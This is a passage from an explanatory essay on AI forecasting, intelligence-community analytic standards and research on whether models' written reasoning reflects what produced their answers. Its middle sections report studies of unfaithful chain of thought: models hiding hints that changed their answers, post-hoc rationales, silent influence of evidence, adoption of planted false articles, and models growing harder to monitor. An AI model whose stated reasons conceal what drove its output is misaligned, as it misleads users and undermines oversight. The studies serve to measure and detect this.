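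These words are much better than an analyst's private vocabulary, but they lose information. The shipping manager's threshold for rerouting was 40%, and "unlikely" covers everything from 20% to 45%, so she could not decide from the word alone whether to reroute. Converting the word back into a number can also make the forecast less accurate. If the analyst's well-founded estimate is 21% and the reader takes "unlikely" to mean 32.5%, the middle of the band, the expected Brier score rises by (0.325 − 0.21)² = 0.013. That is more than the 0.009 improvement Alur and colleagues' system got from its best search tool. The directive doesn't prevent analysts from printing the number beside the word, and an AI forecaster has no reason to leave it out.

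### Likelihood and confidence

The directive distinguishes the *likelihood* of an event from the analyst's *confidence* in the basis for that judgment, which people often conflate in ordinary speech. Confidence depends on factors including the amount and quality of the evidence, the logic and the analyst's understanding of the topic. In Aumann's coin example, one person had watched a single toss and another had watched 298. Both reported a 2/3 likelihood of heads, but the second should have far more confidence in that estimate.

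Analysts may not put a confidence level, such as "high confidence", in the same sentence as a likelihood, because the combination can be ambiguous. A reader could take "We assess with low confidence that an attack is likely" to mean that an attack is likely but the evidence is thin, or that the analysts are hedging and the real chance is nearer to 50%. Using two sentences removes some of the ambiguity: "An attack is likely. We have low confidence in this judgment, because it rests on one intercepted call."

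Likelihood and confidence are not fully independent, even when analysts state them in separate sentences. A National Intelligence University study, which ODNI (2024) released under the Freedom of Information Act, illustrates this with two imaginary countries. An analyst could plausibly have moderate confidence that Sylvania will "probably" invade Freedonia tomorrow, but it makes no sense to have low confidence that Sylvania will "almost certainly" invade, because near-certainty requires strong evidence. With Aumann's coin, a person would need to see at least 18 tosses, all heads, before putting the chance of another head at 95%.

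The study's main finding is that agencies never settled what a confidence level means. The 2007 directive required confidence levels without defining them. Most agencies used the same three (high, moderate and low), but they disagreed about the criteria. All put most weight on source quality. Some also considered the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the chance of deception. Most reports seemed to default to "moderate", which gives the reader very little information.

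Senior officials complained that they could not follow the statements, and in 2013 ODNI told analysts writing for the president's daily briefing to separate confidence from likelihood. The 2015 directive extended this to all analysts. According to the study that ODNI released, the confusion continued, and agencies were still issuing new guidance in December 2018. The study's information ends in April 2019, so practice may have improved since. Its four options were to write better guidance, rebuild the concept, replace it or do nothing.

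In 1976, the US Defense Intelligence Agency also tried two scales: percentages for the probability of a judgment and letters for confidence in the source material. It dropped the experiment. Britain's current guidance, *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025), also has separate frameworks for different aspects of uncertainty. Its "Probability Yardstick" supplies the words for likelihood.

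Separate scales for probability and confidence seem right in principle, but "moderate confidence" implies nothing that anyone can check. An AI forecaster could give the same information more usefully by stating how much a particular piece of news would change its probability. For example, a reader could judge how firm a 35% forecast is from the sentence "A cabinet statement in favour would raise this from 35% to 60%."

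### What Directive 206 adds

A companion rule, ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, requires analysts to add a numbered endnote whenever they cite a source directly or a specific part of the analysis depends on one. The note should lead to the most original usable source, and the reader should be able to see why the source is relevant. Each source also needs a short description of anything that affects its quality, for example that a newspaper reporter relied on one unnamed official.

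The *source summary statement*, which the directive only "strongly" encourages, is its most useful provision for forecasts. Unlike most lists of links, this short passage about the sources as a group covers their strengths and weaknesses, which of them matter most to the main judgments, and where they meaningfully corroborate or contradict each other.

ODNI's sourcing directive also warns against exhaustive source lists and bars analysts from adding background references merely to show how widely they searched. FutureSearch's 212 citations for its colds forecast would be hard to justify under that directive.

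Web pages change, so agencies must keep a record of unstable sources for at least a year. If a report's judgments cover a stated period, the agency must keep the source information for that period or for five years, whichever is shorter. For a forecast made in 2026 about colds in 2040, the obligation would end in 2031, nine years before anyone could score it. Storage is cheap, so an AI company could keep everything until the question resolves. Agencies remove the sources from versions intended for the public.

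### An AI forecast in the directive's form

Suppose a food importer asks an AI system whether Norvania will ban rice exports before 1 June, and the system answers "35%". Here is the same forecast with the lines that the two directives call for. Every detail is invented, including the country.

| Forecast | What the importer can do with the line |
|---|---|
| **Judgment.** Norvania is unlikely (35%) to ban rice exports before 1 June. | Act on it now and score it in June. |
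| **Confidence.** Confidence in this judgment is moderate. The figures on rice stocks are good, but few sources cover the cabinet's views. | Expect news from the cabinet to move the forecast more than further figures on stocks. |
| **Sources.** The government's stock report matters most and has been reliable in the past. Three newspapers report that ministers have discussed a ban, but all three rely on the same official. | Count the newspapers once, and not again if she has already read them. |
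| **Information.** Stocks are 18% below their five-year average. Norvania banned exports in two of the last five years in which they fell this far. | Check the figures and the base rate. |
| **Assumption.** The monsoon has a 25% chance of arriving late. The chance of a ban is 65% if it is late and 25% if it is on time. | Put in her own view of the weather. |
| **Reasoning.** Ministers would prefer to avoid a ban, because it would break a supply agreement with a neighbour. | Accept the facts but reject the interpretation. |
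| **Alternative.** The government is also unlikely (30%) to tax exports instead. | Prepare for an outcome that her question left out. |
| **Indicators.** The forecast would rise if the state grain agency began buying rice or the cabinet called a meeting on food prices. | Decide what to watch and whether to wait. |
| **Change.** Last month's forecast was 15%. The stock report has come out since and accounts for the rise. | See what moved the forecast, and whether she already knew it. |

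The line on the monsoon is most useful to an importer with a good meteorologist. The system's 35% comes from 0.25 × 0.65 + 0.75 × 0.25, which assumes a 25% chance of a late monsoon. If the meteorologist puts that chance at 60%, she can replace the weights and get 0.6 × 0.65 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 49%. If she saw only the 35%, she would know she disagreed with part of the forecast but not how much to adjust it.

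The line on sources could prevent a larger mistake. Suppose she has read two of the newspaper reports and thinks each one doubles the odds of a ban. If she did not know the AI had already used them, she would multiply its odds by four and get 68%. The right answer is still 35%, because the reports all go back to one official whom the AI has already counted.

The rewritten forecast takes about a minute to read, which is reasonable for someone with a shipload of rice at stake but too long for someone who wants to compare fifty countries. The directive allows for this, since analysts are to apply the standards in a way that suits a report's purpose, deadline and readers.

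### Do the standards work?

The standards could make reports easier to check and use, and could also make the judgments more accurate. Researchers have some evidence on whether reviewers can apply the standards consistently, but almost none on whether the standards improve accuracy.

Marcoci and colleagues ran what they believed was the first empirical test of the directive's criteria. They asked people to grade written answers to reasoning problems developed by a US intelligence research agency, using the rating scale that ODNI uses for intelligence reports. Even novices' grades showed at least fair agreement with each other and at least a moderate correlation with experts' grades. Basic training could improve both substantially. However, each problem came with all the information needed to solve it, which is never true of a forecast about Norvania's cabinet.

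The results also depended heavily on how the researchers combined the grades for separate standards into one score. This matters for ranking AI rationales, because one with excellent sources but no alternatives might beat one with poor sources and good alternatives under one formula and lose to it under another. Van Gelder (2019), in *The ODNI Rating Scale Issues Abound*, asks whether reviewers should calculate an overall score at all, and questions the scale's reliability, validity and efficiency. A later paper, *Better together*, concluded that several people must assess a report collectively to use the criteria reliably.

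Mandel, Hendriks and Irwin (2022), in *Policy for promoting analytic rigor in intelligence*, surveyed 108 intelligence professionals, who strongly endorsed every part of the directive and believed that their organisations largely complied. They endorsed the standards on the aims of intelligence more strongly than those on the means. The survey measured only perceived compliance, and an audit of actual reports could well find less. Dhami (2018), in *Towards an Evidence-Based Approach to Communicating Uncertainty in Intelligence Analysis*, found that analysts express uncertainty in widely varying language. They do not use all the phrases in the official vocabularies, and they may give some of them different meanings.

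Apparently no one has published a test of whether following Directive 203 makes forecasts more accurate. Marcoci and colleagues identified the link between good reasoning and accurate judgment as one of three assumptions behind the directive, and left testing it for a future study. "Makes accurate judgments" is one of the nine standards, but a reviewer who grades a report before the event can assess only whether the judgment is clear enough to score later.

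The test would be fairly easy to run with AI. A researcher could give the same model the same articles on several hundred questions, ask for only a probability in half of the runs and a forecast in the directive's form in the other half, and compare the Brier scores. The result would apply to AI forecasters and might not carry over to human analysts. Until someone runs this test, the argument for the directive's form depends on what readers can do with a forecast written that way.

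### Applying the standards to AI

The directive applies to finished analytic products, the documents that agencies send to their readers. It mainly requires a justification, not the analyst's notes, abandoned drafts or passing thoughts. An AI developer could therefore meet most of its requirements with a one-page rationale and no chain of thought. The directive also requires a description of methods, so the developer would need to add a short account of the process. For the Federal Reserve forecast, one sentence on the five runs, their average and the correction would be enough.

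In *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI*, McMahon (2024) works out what two of the nine standards would require of a generative AI tool. McMahon, a US government intelligence analyst, wrote the report as a fellow at Harvard's Belfer Center. In his example, a surveillance team following a suspected spy reports that the suspect drove through stop lights, went the wrong way down a one-way street and pulled over. A tool that summarises this as "the suspect drove evasively" has turned information into a judgment. It should first give the team's observations, with quotation marks around exact wording and a link to the original. It may then suggest that the behaviour looks like an attempt to avoid surveillance, if it cites a source on what such attempts look like.

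If a new report shows that somebody else was driving, the tool should revise every conclusion that depended on the driver's identity. When it offers an alternative explanation, it should also say why it rated that explanation weaker. McMahon sets these requirements but reports no test of whether any tool meets them.

Explaining why a forecast changed may be harder for an AI system than for an analyst who remembers last month's report. A language model usually has no memory of its previous forecast, so the developer has to supply that forecast and its evidence. Separate runs of the same system can differ by 20 points with no new information, as in the Federal Reserve example. If the Norvania forecast rose from 15% to 35% for that reason, attributing the change to the stock report would mislead the importer. The developer could check whether the report mattered by running the system again without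 it.

McMahon also wants AI tools to meet the National Institute of Standards and Technology's principles for explainable AI, one of which is that an explanation should correctly reflect how the system produced its output. This is much more than Directive 203 requires of human analysts, and whether a model's stated reasons can meet it is a separate and difficult question. A good justification may be enough for a reader who can check every source and inference, but the extra requirement matters more when the reader has to take part of the case on trust.

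Some of that trust in human analysts comes from the institution around them. The directive assumes that a trained person wrote the report and has to answer for it. Agencies must review their own products against the standards, ODNI selects areas for wider review each year and reports its findings to Congress, and an ombudsman hears complaints. Nobody can call in a language model to explain why it ignored a source. McMahon therefore proposed adding a paragraph to the directive requiring analysts who use generative AI to rely on their independent judgment and be able to explain their reasoning, evidence and confidence. He also recommended a standing working group on AI and the standards, and a "pre-mortem" involving two committees. One would imagine how agencies might use an AI tool, and the other would work out how that use could lead to an intelligence failure.

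ODNI has not put this paragraph into Directive 203, but it adopted much of the idea elsewhere. Directive 505, *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), makes intelligence staff responsible for any analysis that draws on AI, and they must be able to challenge, reject or replace the AI's findings. Agencies must also tell recipients when AI produced or substantially influenced the data they receive, for example with a watermark, unless secrecy or security prevents it. This partly addresses McMahon's concern that analysts may not know when AI has shaped the material they work from. "When relevant", agencies must design AI so that staff can comply with Directives 203 and 206.

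Most of Directive 505 does not apply to unmodified AI that is free to the public and that staff use lawfully on the same terms as everyone else. An analyst who asks a free chatbot for a forecast may therefore be exempt from most of the directive, although Directive 203 still covers the report she writes.

In December 2024, ODNI issued a standard for citing open and commercial sources. Federal News Network reported that it also covers citations of AI-generated reports and generative AI services. Pangea Research's *Sourcing for OSINT* explains that the standard treats an AI tool as a source, so the analyst has to give enough detail for a reader to judge its reliability. This includes the model's version, the prompt and the settings, because changing any of them can change the answer. For an AI forecast, the system's record on similar questions would serve the same purpose as a note on an informant's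 reliability. A very good source description would state that record, for example "Brier score of 0.12 on 400 questions about trade policy."

None of these rules binds a company that sells AI forecasts to importers. It could quickly adopt the directive's layout, since a language model will fill in the headings "Assumption" and "Alternative" for any forecast, good or bad. Copying the review would take more work. A company that publishes thousands of forecasts a day can't have a person read each one, but it could follow ODNI and review a selection. If 2% of its rationales cite a source that does not support the claim, a random sample of 150 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. An employee would have to open the links, then publish and sign the findings.

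## Does the written reasoning show what produced the number?

An employee who opens a rationale's links can check whether the sources exist and support the claims beside them, but the links don't show whether those sources affected the forecast. The model could have written the same rationale for Norvania's 35% whether it reasoned from the government's stock report or copied a market price.

Telling these cases apart requires an experiment in which researchers change something the model reads or writes and check whether the answer and the reasoning change together. Researchers have mostly used exam questions, which are plentiful and have known answers, but in July 2026 a team published similar tests on AI forecasters.

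### Planting a hint

Turpin and colleagues introduced one such experiment in 2023. A researcher asks a model a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with a hint added, such as that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A. If the model switches from C to A, the hint probably caused the switch, and a faithful chain of thought should mention it. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, ran this test on two models trained to reason at length. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

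Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. A hint changed the answer in 10,276 cases. The share of these cases in which the reasoning acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost double its earlier result. Young's hints were more explicit, the grading was more generous, and the developer may have updated the model between the two tests, so the higher score doesn't show that the model had become more faithful.

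The grading method heavily affects how often reasoning is found to acknowledge a hint. The overall rate was 69.7% when Claude Sonnet 4 was the judge and 82.6% when a keyword search did the first pass and three other models judged the unclear cases. For hints that cited a professor, the two rates were 53.9% and 97.3%. A chain of thought can contain the word "professor" without making clear that the answer depended on the professor. Faithfulness percentages from different studies are therefore hardly comparable, and even one study's percentage is only as reliable as its grading rule.

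A forecaster's most likely "hint" is a market price or another forecaster's number, which is usually helpful. Young cites an experiment on logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time but helpful ones less than 2% of the time. If forecasting models behave the same way, their reasoning will rarely mention the numbers they gain most from copying.

Readers of forecasts also usually see a short rationale instead of the chain of thought, and the rationale can omit things the chain of thought contained. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) compared chains of thought with visible answers in 10,506 cases where a model had followed a misleading hint. In 55.4% of them, the chain of thought contained words related to the hint and the visible answer did not. The reverse happened in 0.5%. In another 11.8%, neither text contained such words. For one model, GPT-OSS-120B,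 93% of the chains of thought contained such words, but none of the 819 visible answers did.

The 55.4% may overstate the problem for forecasts. Young's keywords include ordinary words such as "source" and "pattern", which may appear by chance in a chain of thought thousands of words long. The prompt also told models to select an answer but didn't ask what had influenced it. A developer who asks for a list of influences should get more of them, although the list would still be the model's own report.

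### Cutting and corrupting the reasoning

Also in 2023, Lanham and colleagues cut a model's written reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it, then checked whether the answer changed. If a model gives the same answer after a tenth of its reasoning as after all of it, the other nine-tenths did not produce the answer.

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, used this idea on two large models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. At many points in the reasoning, they tried to predict the model's final answer by forcing it to answer immediately, by having another language model read the text so far, and by using a *probe*. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations, which are the numbers it computes internally while processing text.

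On exam questions that mainly require recall, the probe and the forced answer revealed the model's eventual choice almost from the start, but the reader of the text could not identify it until much later. The model kept weighing options in writing after its answer had settled. On very hard graduate-level science questions, DeepSeek-R1's answer emerged gradually, and the text revealed it at about the same rate as the probe. Boppana and colleagues measured the difference between these rates, with 0 meaning no difference. For DeepSeek-R1, the figure was 0.417 on the recall questions and 0.012 on the hard ones. The contrast was smaller for GPT-OSS-120B, at 0.435 and 0.227. Within the DeepSeek family, the largest model settled earliest on the recall questions, presumably because it knew more of the answers.

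Even when a model needs to reason, it may not need all of what it writes. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) studied only problems on which reasoning had improved the answer. They found that a single sentence often determined the answer, on average around the middle of the text. The rest was often hedging and rechecking, and it had almost no effect on the answer. In one experiment, they altered 20% of the numbers in the reasoning. The answer stayed the same in 95% of runs when the altered numbers came after the decisive sentence, but in only 61% when they came before it.

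So the early reasoning helped produce the answer in these cases. How early the answer settled depended mainly on the model family. For one of Google's Gemma models, it often settled after 13% to 23% of the text, and for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, after 43% to 68%.

A forecast's rationale might end with "Could the cabinet still surprise us? Possibly, but the balance of evidence is against it." That passage might have lowered the probability by ten points or had no effect. *FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the term *post-hoc reasoning* for steps a model constructs to rationalise an answer it has already reached. Such steps are hard to recognise by reading.

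In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) show how hard it is to tell which steps in a model's written reasoning affect its answer. They restarted a model 50 times from each step of its reasoning and counted how often it reached the same final answer. In one geometry solution, two remarks about a possible mistake looked equally important, but one had no effect on the chance of the final answer and the other raised it from about 52% to about 94%. Capable language models picked out the important steps better than a crude baseline, but fell well short of what was achievable.

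### A test on forecasters

Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, applied these methods to forecasting. They work at Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, and at Eternis, which built the two forecasters in the main experiments. Both are small models, with 8 billion and 32 billion parameters. Each receives a question, some background and usually a few news articles. It reasons in writing, then gives a short answer and the probability that it is right. One question was where Rangers and Club Brugge would play the second leg of a Champions League tie.

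The researchers began with *evidence ablation*, deleting one article at a time from the evidence for 354 questions, which gave 1,303 removals. They ran the 8-billion-parameter model three times on each version and averaged its stated probabilities. In 460 cases, removing the article moved the average by more than 5 percentage points. In 107 of those (23%), the reasoning changed no more than it normally does between runs on the same prompt.

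An AI's forecast might fall from 60% to 50% when an article is removed, while its written reasoning stays much the same. Across all the removals, the size of the change in the forecast correlated at only 0.215 with the amount of change in the reasoning. A correlation of 1 would mean that the removals that moved the forecast most also changed the reasoning most.

They also did the opposite, and had another AI model write one misleading article for each of 489 questions. On 81.2% of the questions, the forecaster adopted the false evidence and cited it. On 14.7%, it mentioned the article but did not adopt its evidence. On 2.5%, or 12 questions, it adopted the evidence without mentioning it. The citations are good for transparency, because a reader who checked them would at least find the false article. But adopting false evidence this often is terrible for accuracy, particularly if people start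 planting articles to move forecasts.

Sarfati and colleagues tested how much the reasoning contributed by giving the 32-billion-parameter model an empty reasoning block, so that it had to answer immediately. On 67% of questions, its immediate answer matched the one it most often reached after reasoning. On two sets of questions from another source, the figures were 64% and 56%. The stated probabilities were nearly the same with and without reasoning. Reasoning raised accuracy by 1.9 percentage points. When the immediate answer was wrong, reasoning corrected it only 4% of the time.

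A 67% match between immediate and reasoned answers doesn't rule out that the answer is settled before the reasoning begins, because reasoned answers also vary between runs. When the smaller model reasoned in full, its runs agreed with its most common answer 66% of the time at the most consistent setting, and less often at others. An immediate answer may therefore predict the result of reasoning about as well as another run of reasoning would.

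Finally, they trained probes on the smaller model to estimate whether its answer would be correct. Across all 1,792 removals and planted articles, shifts in the probe's estimate correlated at 0.565 with shifts in the forecast, and the two moved in the same direction 83.6% of the time. The probe's estimate also moved in the 107 cases where the reasoning had not changed.

The probe's estimates were better calibrated than the probabilities the model stated. When the model gave an answer about 93%, it was right only 70% of the time, and when it gave about 75%, it was right 44% of the time. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 9.3 points for the stated probabilities and 4.4 points for the probe. Probing also had this advantage in two models from another developer, so it isn't unique to the Eternis forecaster.

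### How solid are these findings?

The 23% figure is less reliable than it looks. Each forecast in the removal test averaged only three runs, and runs differ even when the prompt stays the same. If none of the articles had any effect and single runs varied with a standard deviation of 4.5 percentage points, two averages of three runs would still differ by more than 5 points about 17% of the time, or in roughly 226 of the 1,303 removals. In about half of those, the reasoning would by chance look no more different than usual. That would produce about 113 apparent cases of silent influence, close to the 107 that Sarfati and colleagues found.

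This does not show that all 107 were accidents. The 460 shifts are about twice as many as this amount of noise would produce, so on these assumptions many of the articles mattered, and some may have mattered without the written reasoning showing it. With 30 runs per prompt instead of three, accidental shifts of this size would almost disappear. The noise may also make the probe look better than it is, because a run that happens to be more confident is likely to differ in both its activations and its stated probability, whether or not an article is missing.

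The study's measure of change in the reasoning is also crude. It combines the word overlap between two texts with the similarity of their character sequences. "Stocks are low, so a ban is likely" and "Stocks are not low, so a ban is unlikely" would count as very similar, although their meanings are opposite, while a paraphrase would count as a large change. The true rate of silent influence could therefore be higher or lower than 23%. Some cases of silent influence may also be harmless. If three newspapers carry the same story, removing one could reasonably lower the model's confidence a little without changing its argument.

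Another difficulty is that the model chooses the answer each probability refers to. If it gave "Ibrox, 60%" with an article and "Jan Breydel Stadium, 60%" without it, its answer would have changed, but the measured shift in probability would be zero. Yes/no questions would avoid this.

The researchers warn that the 23% for removed articles and the 2.5% for planted ones have different denominators, so comparing them does not show that models leave out real evidence but mention fake evidence.

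| | Removed articles | Planted articles |
|---|---|---|
| Cases tested | 1,303 removals | 489 questions |
| Cases in which the forecast responded | 460 | 409 |
| Silent cases | 107 | 12 |
| Silent share of all cases | 8.2% | 2.5% |
| Silent share of cases with a response | 23% | 2.9% |
| What counted as silent | Reasoning text no more different than usual | No mention of the article in any of three runs |

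Silence is more common for removed articles than for planted ones whichever denominator is used, but even these comparisons are doubtful because the criteria for silence differed. A planted-article question counted as open if at least one of its three runs mentioned the article.

Young found almost no relation between a model's size and how often it acknowledged hints, so there is no strong reason to expect larger models to do better. The DeepSeek results suggest that larger models may do worse on questions they can answer from memory.

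Sarfati and colleagues call the probe a "lie detector", which overstates what it does. It estimates how likely an answer is to be correct. A shift in that estimate shows that something has changed inside the model, but not which article caused the change or why. Seeing the shift requires running the model with and without the article, and the two forecasts already show whether the article mattered. A developer could publish that comparison with the forecast. The probe's clearer use is to correct overconfidence. Customers of most commercial systems can't build one, because they don't have access to the model's activations.

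The forced-answer result is more reliable because it doesn't depend on text similarity or small shifts in probability, and it agrees with what Boppana and colleagues found on recall questions. But it applies only to one model and to questions that came with their evidence.

### Reasoning that a model needs

Some researchers think these tests set too high a standard. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, proposed in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) that the chain of thought be treated as a scratchpad rather than a narrative. A person who adds two small numbers in her head has no reason to write down the steps, and it isn't dishonest to leave them out. If she has to multiply two six-digit numbers, she will do most of the work on paper. METR expected that models, similarly, would write out more of their reasoning on harder problems.

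Its researchers gave models mathematics problems that the models could not solve, along with clues to the answers. Some clues simply stated the answer. Others had to be worked out, such as an email containing a riddle about a donkey eating pasta and a note that the answer was the riddle's solution plus 4. In 21,272 runs, the clue was too complex for the model to use without written reasoning. The researchers found only three of these runs in which the model plausibly neither showed its steps nor mentioned the clue, and they were unsure about those.

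This result depends on a relaxed definition of faithfulness, under which the reasoning passes if it either contains every major step or acknowledges the clue. In one of METR's made-up examples, the model works through the clue's arithmetic correctly but says the numbers came from a dream. This passes the relaxed test but fails the strict one, which requires the model to acknowledge the clue. A reader who checked the arithmetic would find it correct but would be badly misled about where the numbers came from. METR also used an unnatural prompt to make the models rely on the clues, which may have led them to mention the clues more often.

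METR then tested whether another language model could tell from the reasoning that a clue was in use, even when the reasoning didn't mention it explicitly. The model detected clue use in 99.3% of cases, with false alarms in 3.8%. This is perhaps not surprising, since the reasoning for a riddle about pasta looks nothing like the reasoning for a hard mathematics problem. A forecast copied from a market price would probably be harder to catch, because an honest forecast would contain the same paragraphs about rice stocks.

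Models seem to depend more on their written reasoning as tasks get harder. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took correct solutions from a small Google model, corrupted one step, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. On school arithmetic problems, the model then gave a wrong answer in only 3.9% of cases, so it nearly always ignored the error or recovered from it. It gave a wrong answer in 22.3% of cases on a broad set of exam questions and 40.9% on a set of hard reasoning tasks. The researchers used different kinds of error on the arithmetic problems than on the others, but matched comparisons confirmed that difficulty was the main cause of the difference. Du and colleagues likewise found that solutions to easier mathematics problems were less likely to contain any step that mattered.

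Even on the hardest tasks, most answers stayed the same when the reasoning was corrupted. Jia and Mu caution that their test shows only whether the text constrains the answer that follows, which it can do without describing what happened inside the model.

As models improve, they can do more without writing anything down. The UK's AI Security Institute warned on 2 December, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's tests, GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any steps. The best earlier model in the tests could only do this for problems that would take about 6 minutes. METR's reassurance covers only tasks that a model cannot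 do without written steps, and there are fewer of those tasks with each generation.

### Which kind of task is forecasting?

Forecasting is difficult mostly because information is missing. A model predicting a cabinet's decision may gain nothing from writing out more steps, because reasoning can't reveal what the ministers have said to each other. The difficulty in METR's experiment was the kind a model can overcome by writing out more steps, as when it multiplies large numbers, so the result doesn't necessarily extend to forecasts.

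The results from Sarfati and colleagues are consistent with this. Their smaller model was right 86% to 94% of the time when one of the articles contained the correct answer, and around 30% of the time when none did. Much of its accuracy came from finding the answer in an article, which a model can do without written reasoning. When the larger model's immediate answer was very uncertain, it was right only 13% of the time even after reasoning. At least for these models, weighing a handful of articles looks more like answering the recall questions than the hard science ones, and the written reasoning is more likely to be post-hoc.

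Other parts of forecasting, such as searching for evidence, may be different. An agent that runs its own searches chooses each query based on what it has already found, and it receives the results only as text. The search log therefore accurately records what evidence the agent saw, but not which evidence it used.

Calculations are another promising case. Suppose a forecast about colds multiplies a 30% chance that a spray reaches the market in time, a 50% chance that enough people use it and a 50% chance that the records can show the effect, giving 7.5%. A leading model might be able to do this without writing it down. But if the calculation is in the text, an experimenter can change the 30% to 60%, let the model continue, and see whether the forecast doubles. This is Jia and Mu's method applied to a different kind of question, and it would take few resources. A developer who ran it on a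 few hundred forecasts would know how often the stated assumptions determine the forecast.

### What unfaithfulness damages

Written reasoning is least reliable when it describes how the model reached its number. The Norvania forecast includes the claims that the stock report "matters most" and "accounts for the rise", but their only support is the model's own explanation, which is poor evidence. The importer should treat both claims as guesses unless the developer has tested them by ablation, which here means rerunning the forecast without the stock report.

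The rest of that forecast is much more useful, because the importer can still check the figures on stocks and past bans and put her own view of the monsoon into the calculation. Evidence can be sound even if it was found after the number was chosen, just as a lawyer can reach a view on instinct and then find the right precedent for it.

Shen and colleagues had experts label nearly 1,200 answers from four models. The experts found 185 correct answers with unfaithful reasoning and 189 wrong answers with faithful reasoning. They had to judge faithfulness from the text, since they could not observe the models' internal reasoning. In more than half of the unfaithful cases, the written reasoning had gaps, contradictions or irrelevant steps. A careful reader can find such faults too, and they undermine the justification whether or not they show how the model reached its answer.

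A rationale that omits a source can also mislead a reader who combines forecasts, even if every statement she checks is accurate, and the omission can do more damage than a weak argument. Suppose a prediction market and an AI forecaster both give a 70% chance of a ban, and the AI's rationale cites only the report on rice stocks. An importer who began at even odds would reasonably treat the two forecasts as separate evidence and conclude that the chance is 84%. But if the model took its number from the market, she has counted the market twice, and the right answer is still 70%.

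A good track record supports a system's probabilities but not its explanations for them. If a system has a Brier score of 0.12 on 400 questions about trade policy, the importer has a good reason to trust its 35%. She has no similar reason to believe its explanation that ministers want to protect a supply agreement, since the system's written explanations may have played no part in producing any of the 400 forecasts. She should give this explanation the same weight she would if an unknown writer had offered it with the same sources.

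## Do better-argued forecasts turn out more accurate?

A reader who knows nothing about a forecast's author can judge the forecast only by its text. If better-argued forecasts tend to be more accurate, the reader could use the rationale to decide how far to trust the probability. Testing this requires many forecasts with written reasons and known outcomes, which forecasting tournaments have produced.

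*Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (Karvetski, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses data from a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015. One question was whether six-party talks with North Korea would resume before 1 January 2014. With twelve days left, a participant gave this a 2% chance, writing that time was running out and that Kim had shown no willingness to discuss nuclear weapons. The researchers kept each person's first rationale on each yes/no question if it had at least ten words, which left 55,463 rationales with a median length of 35 words.

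### Sixty patterns and one score

The researchers described sixty patterns of reasoning, which they call *explanation quality markers*, and recorded in advance whether they expected each to go with better or worse forecasts. "Statistical Reasoning", for example, means using past cases to find a base rate, and "Simplification Bias" means reducing a complicated situation to a simple one. The language model GPT-4o read each rationale together with its probability and marked every pattern as absent (0), partly present (1) or clearly present (2). A statistical procedure then combined the marks into one weighted score. Marking all the rationales cost about $400.

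For single forecasts, the researchers measured accuracy as the difference between the Brier scores of the forecaster and the recent crowd, whose forecast was usually the median of the previous 11. The composite score had a correlation of 0.19 with this measure, compared with 0.06 for older methods of text analysis, which mostly count types of words. For forecasters who wrote at least ten rationales in a season, the composite score's correlation with average accuracy was 0.51, compared with 0.39 for the older methods.

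To see what these correlations mean, suppose someone takes two forecasts at random and bets that the one with the higher score will prove more accurate. With a correlation of 0.19 the bet wins about 56% of the time, and with 0.06 about 52%. The same bet on two forecasters wins about 67% of the time with the composite score and 63% with the older methods. (These percentages assume that scores and accuracy follow bell curves, which is only roughly true.)

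Luck explains much of the gap between 0.19 and 0.51, because it averages out only over many forecasts. The 56% figure applies to the importer, who has only one rationale to read.

Of the 36 patterns that had a clear relationship with forecasters' accuracy, 34 went in the predicted direction. Better forecasts tended to come with specific facts, attention to the time remaining and, above all, a rationale that fitted the number. Worse ones tended to come with extreme confidence, gut feeling, evidence for only one side and what the researchers call "fact-deficient obscuring generalities" (FOG). One of the two exceptions was "Wallowing in Uncertainty", which they had expected to be a bad sign but which was associated with slightly better forecasters.

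These are correlations, so they don't show that adding a base rate to a rationale would improve the forecast. People who look up base rates may simply be more careful in general.

### Why weak forecasts are easier to spot

Karvetski and colleagues also sorted the forecasts into nine equal groups by composite score. Forecasts in the lowest group averaged 0.13 Brier points worse than the crowd, roughly the penalty for saying 41% when the crowd says 20% and the event doesn't happen. In the third group, the gap was only 0.04. Accuracy hardly improved after that, rising by only 0.01 within the middle three groups and 0.02 within the top three. For forecasters, the score still predicted accuracy at higher levels, but the largest gain was again at the bottom.

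A likely reason is that a written rationale can reveal serious errors but not small differences in judgment. Someone who writes "they will never agree" and gives 1% has probably not checked how often similar parties do agree. But two careful people can cite the same base rate and deadline and arrive at 15% and 30%, and their rationales won't show which estimate is closer. The importer can therefore rely on a rationale more safely to reject a forecast than to choose between two competent ones.

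Rejecting weak forecasts helps less when many other forecasts are available. The researchers took the first thirty forecasts on each question and kept only the ten or twenty whose rationales scored best. This barely improved the median forecast, since most outliers already have little effect on a median. Keeping the forecasters whose rationales had scored well on average worked better.

A track record worked better still, at least for judging forecasters. The researchers compared several indicators across successive seasons of the tournament, using a slightly different sample and measure of forecasters' accuracy:

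| Indicator | Correlation with accuracy of single forecasts | Correlation with accuracy of forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in the previous season | 0.13 | 0.70 |
| Making small updates | 0.13 | 0.57 |
| Composite score of rationales | 0.16 | 0.55 |
| Older text methods | 0.05 | 0.43 |
| Length of rationales | 0.03 | 0.30 |

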